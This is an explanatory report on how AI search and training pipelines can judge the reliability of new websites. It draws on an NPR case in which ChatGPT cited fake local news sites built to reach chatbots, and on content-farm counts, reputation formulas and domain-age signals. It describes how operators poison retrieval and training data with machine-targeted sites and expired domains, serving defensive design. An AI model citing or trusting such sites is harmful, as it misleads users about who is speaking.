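# Judging the Reputation of New Websites for AI Retrieval and Training

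## Source reputation and the trouble with new websites

Source reputation is an estimate, made before reading a page, of how likely its publisher is to be reliable. People make such estimates about newspapers without much thought. Search engines have long used something similar to order their results, chatbots that look things up need it to choose which pages to cite, and companies that train language models need it to choose training data. The estimate is easiest to make for a publisher with a track record. A website that appeared last month has no record of corrections and hardly any links from other sites, and polished articles are poor evidence of its reliability now that language models can write fluent news prose.

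An unusually well-documented case comes from the American midterm campaign of 2026. On 30 October NPR, the US public radio network, reported that ChatGPT had repeatedly cited a group of websites that looked like local news outlets and promoted candidates for office, most of them Democrats. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises the investigation. The security firm VisionHeight traced 37 sites. Ten of them posed as local news, each promoting a single Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. One, the Kalamazoo Beacon, described itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. All 16 stories NPR found there were about Sean McCann, a Democrat running in Michigan's 4th district.

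All 37 sites went up on 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. VisionHeight and Andreas Sjöstedt of the forensics firm Erebus, who had no part in VisionHeight's research, both gathered these times from domain registries and from the certificates that browsers use to set up an encrypted connection. NPR took the timing, among other indicators, as a sign that one person or organisation was behind the sites, but could not find out who. The Democrats' House campaign committee denied any involvement, as did one of the promoted candidates.

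On 22 and 23 October, when the sites were five weeks old, NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Gemini and Google search. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, 17 of which pointed to one of the supposed local outlets and two to the network's state-level sites. When NPR asked which House candidates in McCann's district care about affordability, ChatGPT listed him first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Beacon. Gemini cited none of the sites, though it declined to answer seven questions. Neither Google's first page of results nor the AI-written overview that Google adds to its results showed any of the sites.

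NPR wrote the questions itself, about the sort of race the network covered, so 19 out of 37 is not the rate at which voters in general would have encountered these sites. It also initially asked each question only once, and a chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. After hearing from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, NPR ran one of the questions five times. The Beacon appeared in all five answers, so its citation for that question was not a chance result, although only some of the answers still described McCann's plan as the most detailed.

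Google's clean result in the late-October test is harder to interpret. VisionHeight's report showed at least one of the sites on Google's first page in early October, above Ballotpedia, an established reference site on American elections. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation in that case and acted on it. The test therefore cannot show whether Google's ranking system resisted the network or had already been corrected.

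The sites misled readers about who was speaking. Most were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records, and NPR's complaint did not rest on invented facts. But someone who sees a citation to the Kalamazoo Beacon will take it for the judgement of a local newsroom, when the whole publication exists to promote one man. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that campaigns will naturally want their message to reach chatbots, but that posing as news outlets crosses into deception. A fact-checker going through the articles sentence by sentence could easily have passed them, which is a good reason to judge the publisher separately from the page.

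### Cold start

Engineers call the problem of judging a source with no history *cold start*. The term comes from recommender systems, where a new film has no ratings. Honest and dishonest new websites look much alike. Suppose two laid-off reporters had started a real news site in Kalamazoo on the same September day. By late October they too would have had a five-week-old domain, a few dozen stories at most and almost no links from other sites. A rule that distrusts young domains would treat their site the same as the Beacon, but giving newcomers the benefit of the doubt would let in all 37 sites.

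Waiting for a new site to build a reputation does not solve the problem either, because an operator who can register a new name for very little money can also abandon one with a bad reputation. Some questions also need answers by a fixed date, such as those about a city council election, and very little may ever be published about the candidates. One of the 37 sites, the Wolverine State Report, covered five city council candidates in Michigan, and ChatGPT cited it every time NPR asked about one of them. The likely explanation is a data void, a question on which few good pages exist, so the system retrieves poor ones. A low reputation score does little good there if the system uses it only to rank pages, because a bad page still comes first when there are no better ones. For the score to matter, the system must be able to answer that it found no source good enough.

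The network's operator also set up the sites for machines to read. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the sites explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers, many articles were written as questions and answers, and every site had a plain-text file listing its articles for language models. Alisha Ukani, a researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites have no such file. The file is therefore mildly suspicious on a small-town news site, though a legitimate publisher that wants chatbots to quote it also has good reason to add one.

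### Where reputation enters the pipeline

A system that answers questions from the web or trains on it can use reputation at three points, and a mistake has different consequences at each.

The first is crawling. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages, and since it cannot fetch everything, its owner has to decide which sites it visits, how often and how thoroughly. A reputation score can guide those choices. Errors here are easy to miss because, if the crawler skips a new site, the system never collects the articles that might have justified a better score. Publishers also influence this stage by stating which crawlers they allow. Many established newspapers now refuse AI crawlers, while the 37 sites welcomed them, so the pages open to crawlers already lean towards publishers who are eager for machines to read their work.

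The next stage is retrieval, where a search component pulls candidate pages from an index for each question and ranks them, and the language model writes its answer from the top few. Reputation can be a weight in that ranking or a cut-off that excludes pages below it. The system can also pass it to the model as a note with the page, so that the answer tells the user that the only source is a five-week-old site. Mistakes at this stage are at least visible and can be corrected quickly. NPR could catch ChatGPT's because the links were available to check, and an operator who learns of a bad site can drop it before the next question arrives.

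Training is the slowest of the three and the hardest to undo. The builders of a training set collect billions of pages, discard most of them and train the model on the rest. Reputation is one way to decide which sites to keep. The finished model doesn't cite the pages it was trained on, and removing the effect of a bad site may require training again. But the decision isn't urgent, because a training set that leaves out a five-week-old site this year can include it next year, once the site has a record to judge.

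The same site can therefore deserve different treatment in crawling, retrieval and training. Fetching a page doesn't mean trusting it, so the rules for crawling new sites can be lenient. Retrieval should depend on the question and on what other sources are available, and the standards for including a site in training data can be strict.

### How many content farms there are

Most of the worry about new websites concerns content farms, which mass-produce cheap articles for advertising money or influence, now mostly using AI with little human checking. The most cited count comes from NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites and sells the ratings. In March 2026 it listed 3,006 AI content farms, more than double the number a year before, and was finding 300 to 500 new ones a month.

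A site is listed if a substantial portion of its content comes from AI, it does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that human journalists wrote it. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's running tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, adds a fourth condition, requiring strong evidence that the content is published without significant human oversight. A newsroom that drafts with AI, edits every story and doesn't disclose this would meet the first three conditions but not the fourth. Both pages give the same total of 3,006, so the two definitions presumably describe one list, but a buyer of the data would want to know which one was applied. The tracker's example of missing oversight is an article with a chatbot's error message left in it, and an operator who uses a good model and takes a little care will leave fewer of those.

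The sites tend to have generic names, such as Times Business News, and publish dozens of articles a day. Most seem to be run for money, but NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe. The commercial sites can still do harm. In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl, but the story carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other large brands.

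The count relies on a detector from Pangram Labs to flag sites where much of the text appears to come from AI, and NewsGuard's analysts then remove false positives. The described procedure doesn't include checking sites the detector passed over, so the list should have few false positives but be quite incomplete. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reports that NewsGuard itself, in an earlier study, thought the true number was likely much higher. NewsGuard and Pangram both sell detection, so they have a commercial interest in the problem looking large, but the method probably undercounts the sites.

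A pace of 300 to 500 sites a month means that NewsGuard's discoveries had sped up recently, because even if it had found all 3,006 sites in the preceding twelve months, the average would be only 250 a month. Farms may have been multiplying faster, or the new automated detector may have been turning up old ones. If the pace held, the list would have reached between 5,600 and 7,400 sites by early December 2026. That is an extrapolation, and NewsGuard has published no such figure.

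Counts from France suggest how much NewsGuard's list may leave out. Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist who works with the French technology news outlet Next, has been collecting AI-generated news sites since early 2024. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) put his total at over 4,000 in July 2025, nearly all in French. A year later, *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reported more than 15,000 in French alone. Next's list had reached about 20,000 by November 2026, according to *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (LaLIST, 2026), a bulletin from the information service of France's national research centre. Manach's mostly French list was already longer in July 2025 than NewsGuard's 16-language list was eight months later.

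The two lists measure different things. Next's covers massively AI-generated sites, some of which may disclose their use of AI or may not look much like news. Still, if just one in six of Next's sites met NewsGuard's definition, the French farms alone would outnumber the entire March count. Manach's totals also grow with the effort he puts in, so the jump from 4,000 to 15,000 overstates how fast the sites multiplied.

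Jordaan adds, more hopefully, that fewer than 300 operators run most of the AI news sites. If "most" means more than half of the 15,000 sites, each operator runs over 25 on average. A system that could tell which sites belong together would have to make a few hundred decisions instead of many thousands.

People read and cite these sites. Journal du Net's *Près de 4 français sur 10 consultent des sites d'information générés par l'IA* (2026) reported on an audience study by Next, the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie and the publishers' association Le Geste. The study found that nearly four in ten French people visit such sites and that the most exposed are over 50. LaLIST also reported that Wikipedia had found more than 30,000 references leading to 2,187 of the sites on Next's list. Some of those references may date from before a site turned to AI. Even so, search engines and training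 sets rely heavily on Wikipedia, so a reference there can make a farm seem more reputable than it is. Truong's *IA et faux médias* (2026) announced that Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France, would work with Next on a moderation tool aimed at these farms.

Neither list would necessarily include the 37 sites from the midterms. VisionHeight thought the operator may have used AI to fill out the articles, but 16 stories in five weeks is far fewer than dozens a day, and if a person wrote or edited them, the site falls outside NewsGuard's definition. A farm detector and a reputation score overlap, but a score has to handle every kind of new site, including small, carefully written ones.

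### Likelihood ratios and log-odds

Any single signal that a site is honest or dishonest will be wrong some of the time, so a score has to weight each signal by its strength and combine them. The standard measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which here is the share of honest sites that show a signal divided by the share of content farms that do. If 60% of honest new sites name an editor who answers the phone, and 15% of farms do, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 15, or 4. A ratio above 1 counts in a site's favour, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the signal is useless.

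The ratio multiplies the odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If 20 out of 100 new news sites are honest, the odds that any one of them is honest are 20 to 80, or 1/4. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 1, an even chance. Counting the sites gives the same result, because 12 of the 20 honest sites (60%) and 12 of the 80 farms (15%) have such an editor, so the two groups are equal in number.

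Multiplying many fractions is awkward, so people usually take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. In base 2, odds of 1/4 become −2, a likelihood ratio of 4 becomes +2, and even odds become 0. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Signal | Honest new sites | Content farms | Likelihood ratio | Log-odds (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names an editor who answers the phone | 60% | 15% | 4 | +2 |
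| Registered within minutes of dozens of similar sites | 2% | 16% | 1/8 | −3 |

A site that starts at −2 and shows both signals ends at −2 + 2 − 3 = −3, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 8, or about an 11% chance of being honest. A missing signal also changes the score. Honest sites lack an editor who answers the phone 40% of the time, and farms lack one 85% of the time. The ratio is a little under 1/2, so a site without such an editor loses about one point.

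Real data can go into the same calculation, though only roughly. The Pew Research Center looked for signs of AI writing or editing in a sample of English-language web pages. *Vous lisez l'IA sans le savoir* (Rakt, 2026) reports that 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's launch showed such signs. *L'IA envahit le web moins vite que prévu* (Bada, 2026) puts the share across the whole sample at about one in ten, and contrasts it with an earlier warning from the EU police agency Europol that 90% of the web could be synthetic by 2026. Suppose that 35% of honest new sites and 95% of farms show signs of AI text. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.37, or −1.4 in log-odds, which is less than half the weight of the batch registration in the table. Pew counted pages rather than sites, and its sample must include some farms, so the true figure for honest sites could differ a good deal. But AI text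 alone looks like modest evidence against a site, because so many legitimate writers now use it.

Adding the numbers is correct only when the signals are independent within each group. The registration and certificate records for the 37 sites both pointed to 15 September, so a score that subtracted points for a new domain and then again for a new certificate would count the same fact twice.

Likelihood ratios also become outdated, because adversaries respond to them. If farm operators notice that a working phone number earns trust and start paying somebody to answer calls, the 15% in the table climbs towards 60%, the ratio falls towards 1 and the signal adds almost nothing to the sum. How soon that happens depends on the forgery cost, meaning the money and waiting time an adversary must spend to show the signal on one more site. A signal that separates honest sites from farms well this year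 may be worth very little by next year if it costs pennies to imitate.

The starting number matters just as much. If 80 of every 100 new sites were honest, a site would start at +2, and the same two signals would leave it at +1, a 67% chance of being honest instead of 11%. NewsGuard and Next count the farms, but neither counts the honest sites that launch in the same months, so we can't tell from the published figures which starting number is closer to the truth.

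## How much trust a new website should start with

A reputation system must score a new site before anyone has checked its articles. It can start the site with no trust, so that nothing the site publishes counts until it has earned some. It can start the site with average trust, meaning the reliability of a typical new site. Or it can put every new site on probation, keeping trust low for a period whatever the site publishes, and then decide how much to trust it.

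The trust a new website starts with affects fairness to newcomers, but it also sets the lowest trust that any operator has to accept. Operators can replace a site that has a bad reputation with a new one, which researchers call whitewashing. If new sites start at 50 out of 100, an operator whose site has fallen to 30 can regain 20 points by starting a new one.

### Free names and the dues newcomers pay

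Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in their 2001 paper *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Van Deursen's seminar slides of the same name explain their model. Players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. After every round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up each name's history, but any player can take a new name for free.

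If players could not change their names, it would be enough to cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except players who broke this rule in the last round. Cheating would gain a player 1 and lose them 2 in the next round. When new names are free, the rule fails because a cheat can keep the extra 1 and return under a new name, and everyone will cooperate with them as a newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is to have newcomers cooperate while letting the established players they meet cheat them some of the time. If this happens in a share q of such meetings, an established player does better than a newcomer by an average of q(2 − α) per round. A player who cheats and restarts loses that advantage for one round, provided the player is still in the game, which has probability 1 − α. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once q(2 − α)(1 − α) reaches 1. If a tenth of the players are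 new each round, q has to be about 0.58, so honest newcomers are cheated in more than half of their meetings with established players.

The average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), a loss of about 5% when α is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better. Van Deursen also covers a harsher rule under which everyone stops cooperating permanently once anyone cheats. It needs no dues, but a single mistake ends all cooperation. Waiving the dues after a round without cheating helps slightly, and a search engine could similarly shorten probation in months when it finds few farms.

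Other assumptions give the same trade-off. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* studies strategies that spread or die out according to how well they do. It finds that players who discriminate by reputation beat whitewashers only if they rarely cooperate with strangers, which leaves everyone worse off.

Nearly all the newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's game are honest, and the dues exist to keep established players in line. On the web, many new sites are farms that never meant to behave honestly, so a starting level of trust also has to screen them out. The 5% loss comes from a game with invented payoffs, so it doesn't estimate what search users lose. But the game's main tradeoff does apply to the web. When names are nearly free, a system can't be generous to strangers and also hold offenders accountable for their records.

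### The starting value in a formula

Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail's beta reputation system (2002) is a simple way to turn a record into a score. If checkers have found r good articles and s bad ones, the score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A site with no record scores 1/2, as if it had already published one good article and one bad one. The formula takes its name from the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about an unknown proportion. A more general version separates the starting trust, a, from its weight, W, which is the number of imaginary articles behind it:

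(r + aW) / (r + s + W).

Setting a = 1/2 and W = 2 gives back the original formula. Suppose a system cites a site freely once its score reaches a threshold t. A site that makes no errors needs W(t − a)/(1 − t) checked articles to get there. This requirement for new sites rises as the starting trust a falls and as its weight W grows. The settings below are illustrative and use a threshold of 0.8.

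| Starting trust (a) | Weight (W) | Good articles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 40 |

Giving a new website less trust until it has published a set number of accurate articles burdens small newsrooms more than content farms. A farm that publishes dozens of pages a day can put out 30 accurate weather reports and match summaries by tomorrow. A two-person newsroom working at the Kalamazoo Beacon's pace of 16 stories in five weeks would need more than nine weeks. Capping how many articles count per day fixes most of this, but in effect it turns the requirement back into a waiting period.

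The right value for *a* is the share of new sites that are honest. Counts of honest new sites are scarce, but Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, tracks one group of them, local news startups. Metzger (2025), in *State of Local News Report*, found more than 300 in the United States over five years, just under 80% of them digital. Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) gives 287 for 2022 to 2026. Both counts work out to about five a month, while NewsGuard was finding 300 to 500 content farms a month.

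Those figures aren't comparable, because NewsGuard covers 16 languages and Medill covers only American local news that its researchers judged original and consistent. Taken literally, the figures put the honest share at 1 or 2%. If Medill's startups were one in twenty of the honest news sites launched in those languages, the share would be between 17% and 25%. We can't tell from the data where in that range the true share lies, and the table shows how much depends on it.

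### How long probation has to last

Probation deters an operator if a site costs more to start than it can earn before the system catches it. Suppose a site earns g dollars a day once the system trusts it, the system catches it T days after launch, and a replacement costs c dollars. With a probation of Q days, the site earns for only T − Q days. The operator loses money when g(T − Q) is less than c, so probation has to last more than T − c/g days.

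In an illustrative case where a farm earns $5 a day, takes 60 days to detect and costs $12 to restart, probation has to last about 58 days. If detection takes 20 days, about 18 days of probation are enough. The restart cost shortens probation by only 2.4 days, so nearly all of the gain comes from faster detection.

The formula treats T as a fixed date, which makes probation look more effective than it is. In practice, some farms survive much longer than others, and those farms earn most of the money. If the system instead has the same small chance of catching a site every day, with the same averages, a site that gets through probation earns an average of $300 in the slow case and $100 in the fast one. Probation then has to be long enough that few farms get through it.

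| Average time to catch a farm | Probation needed if every farm is caught on schedule | Probation needed if detection is a daily gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | about 58 days | about 192 days |
| 20 days | about 18 days | about 41 days |

Both columns assume that the system looks for farms while they are on probation. If it investigates only after users complain about a citation, the 60 days start when probation ends, and the operator earns 5 × 60 − 12 = $288 per site no matter how long probation lasts. Someone therefore has to crawl and check new sites during probation, before users see them. The checks also have to continue afterwards, because an operator can publish harmless articles until probation ends and then change what the site publishes.

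One operator can also wait out probation with many sites at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analyzes networks where one party poses as many, which defeats any system that relies on its members being separate. John Douceur considered a system that tests each identity by demanding a scarce resource, such as computing power. He proved that if the tests don't all run at once, one attacker can pass any number of them, since the same computer can take each test in turn. Probation is weaker still, because waiting uses up nothing even when the tests do run together, so all 37 midterm sites would have finished probation on the same day.

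The calculation changes when the operator has a fixed deadline. The 37 sites went up on 15 September 2026 and the midterms were on 3 November, so a 58-day probation would have kept them out until 12 November, when their citations were of little use. An 18-day probation would have ended on 3 October, a month before the election. But the operator could have got around the 58-day probation by registering the sites in July, and such an operator's gains can't be measured in money. The formula fits commercial farms better than campaigns. Even for farms, g should include only the income that depends on the system's trust, because a farm that gets its readers from social media loses nothing by waiting for a chatbot to cite it.

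### What probation costs honest startups

If 60 American local news startups a year are each held back for 58 days, together they lose about ten years of visibility. They lose about 32 years if the delay is 192 days, and about three if it is 18. These totals don't show who bears the loss, though even the largest looks tolerable when weighed against thousands of content farms.

Most local news startups open in places that already have other news sources. Metzger found over 90% of digital-only local news sites in metropolitan counties. A chatbot that ignores a new Chicago site for two months can still cite other newspapers. But the Medill Local News Initiative counts 238 counties with no professional local news source, 26 more than a year earlier. In those counties, a new site may be the only one reporting on the school board. Putting it on probation would then withhold the only good source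 and leave a data void.

Probation also comes at a bad time, because a news site most needs readers and donors to find it in its first months. Tim Franklin, who directs Medill's local news work, told Poynter, a journalism institute, that about as many startups used to close each year as were founded, and that a net increase has appeared only in the last couple of years. How many startups would close because of probation is unknown, since search and chatbots are only some of the ways people find a local site. But the harm surely grows faster than the length of the delay, because a newsroom with six months of savings can survive an 18-day delay but may not survive one of 192 days.

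A system can soften this by restricting new sites during probation instead of excluding them. It could cite a new site with a note on its age, or require a second source before repeating the site's claims. These measures also let the farm earn some of its $5 a day during probation, so probation must last longer to deter it.

### Paying with money, identity or a sponsor

A publisher could pay dues in money instead of waiting, by posting a bond that the system returns after good behaviour and keeps if the site turns out to be a farm. With the illustrative numbers, a farm caught after 60 days can earn $300, so a bond of a little over $288 on top of the $12 restart cost would remove the profit without any probation. A smaller bond would shorten the probation. For example, one that raises the total cost of a restart from $12 to $100 cuts it from 192 days to about 65.

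Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees, and van Deursen explains that a fee is in theory better than dues because it deters restarts without mistreating anyone. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat shuts out poor honest players. A $288 bond on each of the 358 sites that NewsGuard links to the Russian operation Storm-1516 would total about $103,000, which a state could easily pay. Sixty American startups would together tie up about $17,000 a year, though each would owe several bonds if every search engine and chatbot required its own. Axios (2025) reported that nearly half of new digital local outlets are nonprofits that depend on philanthropy. Metzger reviewed the 10,000 largest journalism grants over five years and found that 98% of the money went to organisations in urban areas, so a bond would do the most harm in the places that probation already hurts most. Someone would also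 have to decide when a publisher forfeits its bond, and a company that competes with publishers for readers would be a poor judge.

A verified identity directly counters whitewashing, because an operator who can't change names can't escape a bad record. The publisher's name needn't be public. Van Deursen describes a scheme in which an intermediary gives each person a single lifetime identifier without revealing who holds which, and everybody distrusts participants who lack one. Ford and Strauss proposed issuing such identifiers at gatherings called pseudonym parties, which people must attend in person. This avoids Douceur's objection about tests taken in turn, because nobody can attend two parties at the same time.

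Fewer than 300 operators run most of the French farms, so a limit of one trusted site per person would cut their thousands of sites to a few hundred, unless they paid other people to lend their names. Each extra trusted site would then cost them whatever a stranger charges for the use of a name. Legitimate publishers with several titles would need an exemption, which farms would also try to use, and exiled reporters or anonymous whistleblowers would have to trust the intermediary with their safety. No such intermediary exists for the web. Domain registries prevent two sites from sharing a name, but they don't stop one person from owning many names.

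Douceur concluded that without a trusted authority, large systems can't reliably tell whether two strangers are different people. Early follow-up research made little progress beyond that. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers into eleven approaches and found that about half of them either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it. Tests of effort are a poor substitute for a trusted authority, because if the weakest honest member can pass a test once, an attacker with fifty times that member's resources can pass it fifty times. For example, requiring three original stories a week would exclude a struggling two-person newsroom long before it hindered an operator with a good language model.

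### Vouching, and why the score needs an anchor

The remaining option is for an established site to sponsor a new one. Douceur showed how this can be abused if every accepted site may sponsor others. If a system admits any site with three sponsors, an operator who gets three sites admitted honestly can use them to sponsor as many more as it likes.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved a more general result about scores computed from who links to or vouches for whom. No such score is safe from Sybil attacks if it is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of connections, so renaming the sites would change nothing. Suppose ten real newspapers link to one another, and the one with the most links scores highest. An operator then builds ten fake newspapers with the same pattern of links. Because the score depends only on the pattern, the fake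 counterpart of the top newspaper scores exactly as high as the real one, although no real site has ever linked to it.

Breaking the symmetry means naming certain sites as trustworthy in advance and measuring every other site's trust from them. One method caps how much trust each link can carry and scores a site by how much trust can reach it from the trusted sites. If only one real newspaper links to a group of fake sites, and that link can carry one unit of trust, no fake site can score above one, however densely the fakes link to each other. The cap does little to limit the number of fakes, though, so fifty of them could each score one. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) argues that systems in which members do work for one another need stronger conditions than Cheng and Friedman's.

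An anchored score gives nothing to an honest new site that no trusted publisher has linked to, so for that site it is the same as the no-trust option. Sponsorship can help if the sponsor has something to lose, such as when its own score drops if a site it recommended turns out to be a farm. Without that risk, even an honest sponsor can be careless. Metzger found that Patch, a long-established American network of local news sites, had grown from just under 2,000 sites to more than 11,000 in a year, and that almost all of the new sites were collections of aggregated news briefs. Only 535 Patch sites offered original local reporting. If every site had automatically inherited Patch's reputation, a system would have trusted about twenty sites for every one that did original local reporting.

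A penalty makes sponsors cautious, so they recommend people they already know. Reporters who have left a city newspaper can find an editor to vouch for them, but someone starting a site in a county whose last newspaper has closed has no local publisher to ask. Trade associations for small news outlets would probably have to vouch for such applicants, and they would need staff to check people they have never met.

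## Reading a domain's age and registration record

Every waiting rule needs a start date. For judging trust, that should be the day the present operator began running the site, but no public record gives it. The day somebody registered the site's domain, its web address, is the obvious substitute. It would have worked for the Kalamazoo Beacon, but it fails when a content farm has bought the address of a defunct newspaper.

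### Four dates that pass for a site's age

| Date | Where to find it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The registry, which keeps the master list for an ending such as .com | It can survive a change of owner |
| First certificate | Public certificate logs | Coverage is patchy before about 2018, so old sites can look younger than they are |
| First capture | The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages, or a search engine's own crawl history | Crawlers can miss a small site for months, and publishers can refuse them |
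| Start of the present operator | No public record | The system has to infer it from the other dates and from the site's content |

If an owner stops paying for a domain name and the registry deletes it, whoever registers it next gets a new registration date. But the old date usually stays if the owner sells the name, or if the registrar, the company that sells names to the public, auctions a lapsed name before the registry deletes it. A recent date is therefore good evidence of a new start, but an old date is weak evidence about who publishes there now.

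The records also have gaps. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, looked up 575 disinformation sites that had gone offline or changed use, and could rebuild the technical records of only 368 from registration histories, certificate logs and the Wayback Machine.

Until 2018 the registration record usually included the owner's name and contact details, so a sale often showed up as a change in the owner's name. In March 2018 Krebs on Security, a news site about cybercrime, reported that new European privacy law would probably cut off researchers' access to this information for at least six months from the end of May. Registrars still withhold most owners' personal details, though the dates, the registrar and the name servers (the machines that direct visitors to a site) remain public. This protects people who publish from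 home, but it also hides the field that would best reveal a new operator. Payne (2026), in *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’*, searched for the people behind the South Florida Standard and showed how easily such operators stay hidden.

### What registration data can predict

Registration data has worked best against spammers and phishers. Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues (2016), in *PREDATOR*, built a system that flags a domain at registration, before it hosts anything. They reasoned that people who expect to lose their domains buy them differently from people who expect to keep them. According to Princeton University's *New tool detects malicious websites before they cause harm* (2016), criminals typically buy many names at once to get bulk discounts, and often choose slight variations on one name. The system uses 22 such features, which also include digits and random-looking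 strings, according to TheDomains' *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016).

The researchers tested it on five months of registrations, covering 12.8 million .com and .net domains. It caught 70% of the malicious sites and wrongly flagged 0.35% of the legitimate ones. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.35 to 70, or 1/200, which lowers a log-odds score by about 7.6 points. An unflagged domain gains about 1.7 points. People were registering more than 80,000 domains a day at the time, so the same error rate would have flagged up to 280 legitimate buyers daily. Nick Feamster, one of the researchers, suggested that registrars treat a flag as a reason to wait and investigate before selling the name.

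A score for news sites shouldn't use those numbers. The researchers checked the domains they flagged against blacklists of malicious sites, and criminals discard such domains quickly. Desmet's *Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in the EU TLD* cites an earlier study by Hao and others in which 60% of spammers' domains were active for only one day after registration. A content farm needs its address for months, so its operator has good reason to choose a few names carefully and buy them one at a time. When farm operators do buy in batches, the timing is more useful as evidence of common ownership.

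Newer work finds that most malicious domains are very young. Of the domains that *MANTIS* (2025) predicted to be malicious, 75.8% were less than a month old and 96.1% less than a year old. But youth is weak evidence against a site that a system has never seen before. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1 because most honest sites in that group are young too.

*MANTIS* also reports that the average time from a domain's registration to its first recorded lookup by a visitor is ten days for benign domains and two for malicious ones. An operator could fake that signal by waiting eight more days before using the domain. Age is more informative when combined with the domain's name. *INFERMAL* (2025) treats a domain as probably malicious because it contained "chase", the name of an American bank, and was one day old. The equivalent for news would be a week-old domain with the name of an existing or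 closed newspaper.

Old domains can also be dangerous. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) followed phishing domains over 39 months and classified 66.1% of them as registered for abuse. The rest were legitimate domains that attackers had compromised. Blocklists took a median of 16.3 days to list the domains registered for abuse and 86 days to list the compromised ones, which gave attackers on compromised domains about five times as long before they were listed. Mixing the two groups would blur the effect of age, and *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) also separates them before examining how soon after registration malicious domains are detected.

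#### A classifier for disinformation sites

Hounsel and colleagues tested whether registration data could identify disinformation sites. They trained a classifier on 551 disinformation sites, 553 authentic news sites and 555 sites of other kinds, using 33 features of each site's domain, certificate and hosting but no article content. Given a random disinformation site and a random site of another kind, the classifier rated the disinformation site as more suspicious about 95% of the time. Most of that performance came from the domain features, which are available before a site publishes anything.

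The researchers then ran the classifier for five days on 1,326,151 websites drawn from live feeds of registrations, certificates and social media posts. They checked 100 sites it had labelled as disinformation, and only 5 were. Much of the drop in precision is due to the rarity of disinformation sites. If one site in 300 is disinformation, a classifier that catches 90% of those sites and wrongly flags 5% of all others will be right about only 6% of the sites it flags.

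Hounsel and colleagues considered their classifier good enough for a tool that passes candidates to human reviewers, and in a short pilot it found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported. As an automatic filter, it would wrongly penalise 19 sites for each disinformation site it caught. The researchers also acknowledge a possible flaw in the training data. Only about a third of the disinformation sites were still active, while all the news sites were, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise dead websites.

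It's hard to say from this work how much age itself contributed. The researchers call a domain's lifespan one of the most predictive features, but it comes 22nd out of 33 in their ranking, just behind the time since registration. These two features overlap, and this kind of ranking tends to split importance between overlapping features, so together they probably matter more than either rank suggests. The top feature is whether the domain name contains a news word such as "herald", which helps to separate news-like sites from the rest of the web but can't distinguish real news sites from fake ones.

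The ninth feature is whether the owner's details are hidden, which the classifier detects by looking for words such as "proxy" and "redacted" in the record. Since 2018, registrars have commonly removed these details automatically, so this feature doesn't distinguish publishers who chose to hide their details from those whose registrar removed them. That counts against small, honest publishers, particularly individuals.

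### How operators acquire age

An operator can register a name a year early and wait, which costs one more annual fee per name. At the $12 a site used in the earlier illustration, an operator who wants five domains a month, each a year old, has to keep 60 in stock, at $720 a year. The delay matters only in the first year, because after that there are always aged names ready. A name held this way has an old registration date but usually no articles or archive captures from the waiting period, so a system that checks all the dates should detect the empty year.

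Buying an expired domain gives a new site a publishing history, links from other sites and sometimes readers who remember the name. Closed newspapers are one source of these domains, and Twin Cities Business' *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave* cites a count of at least 2,500 American newspapers that had closed since 2005. In Press Gazette's *Google promises Discover fix as more fake AI stories top rankings*, Jean-Marc Manach said most operators of French AI-generated sites buy expired domains. His list stood at 8,300 sites at the time. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, one entrepreneur in Serbia runs more than 2,000 revived sites, including the former sites of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and an official Vatican website. Whoever buys an expired domain can also get altered text into training sets that still list its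 old addresses.

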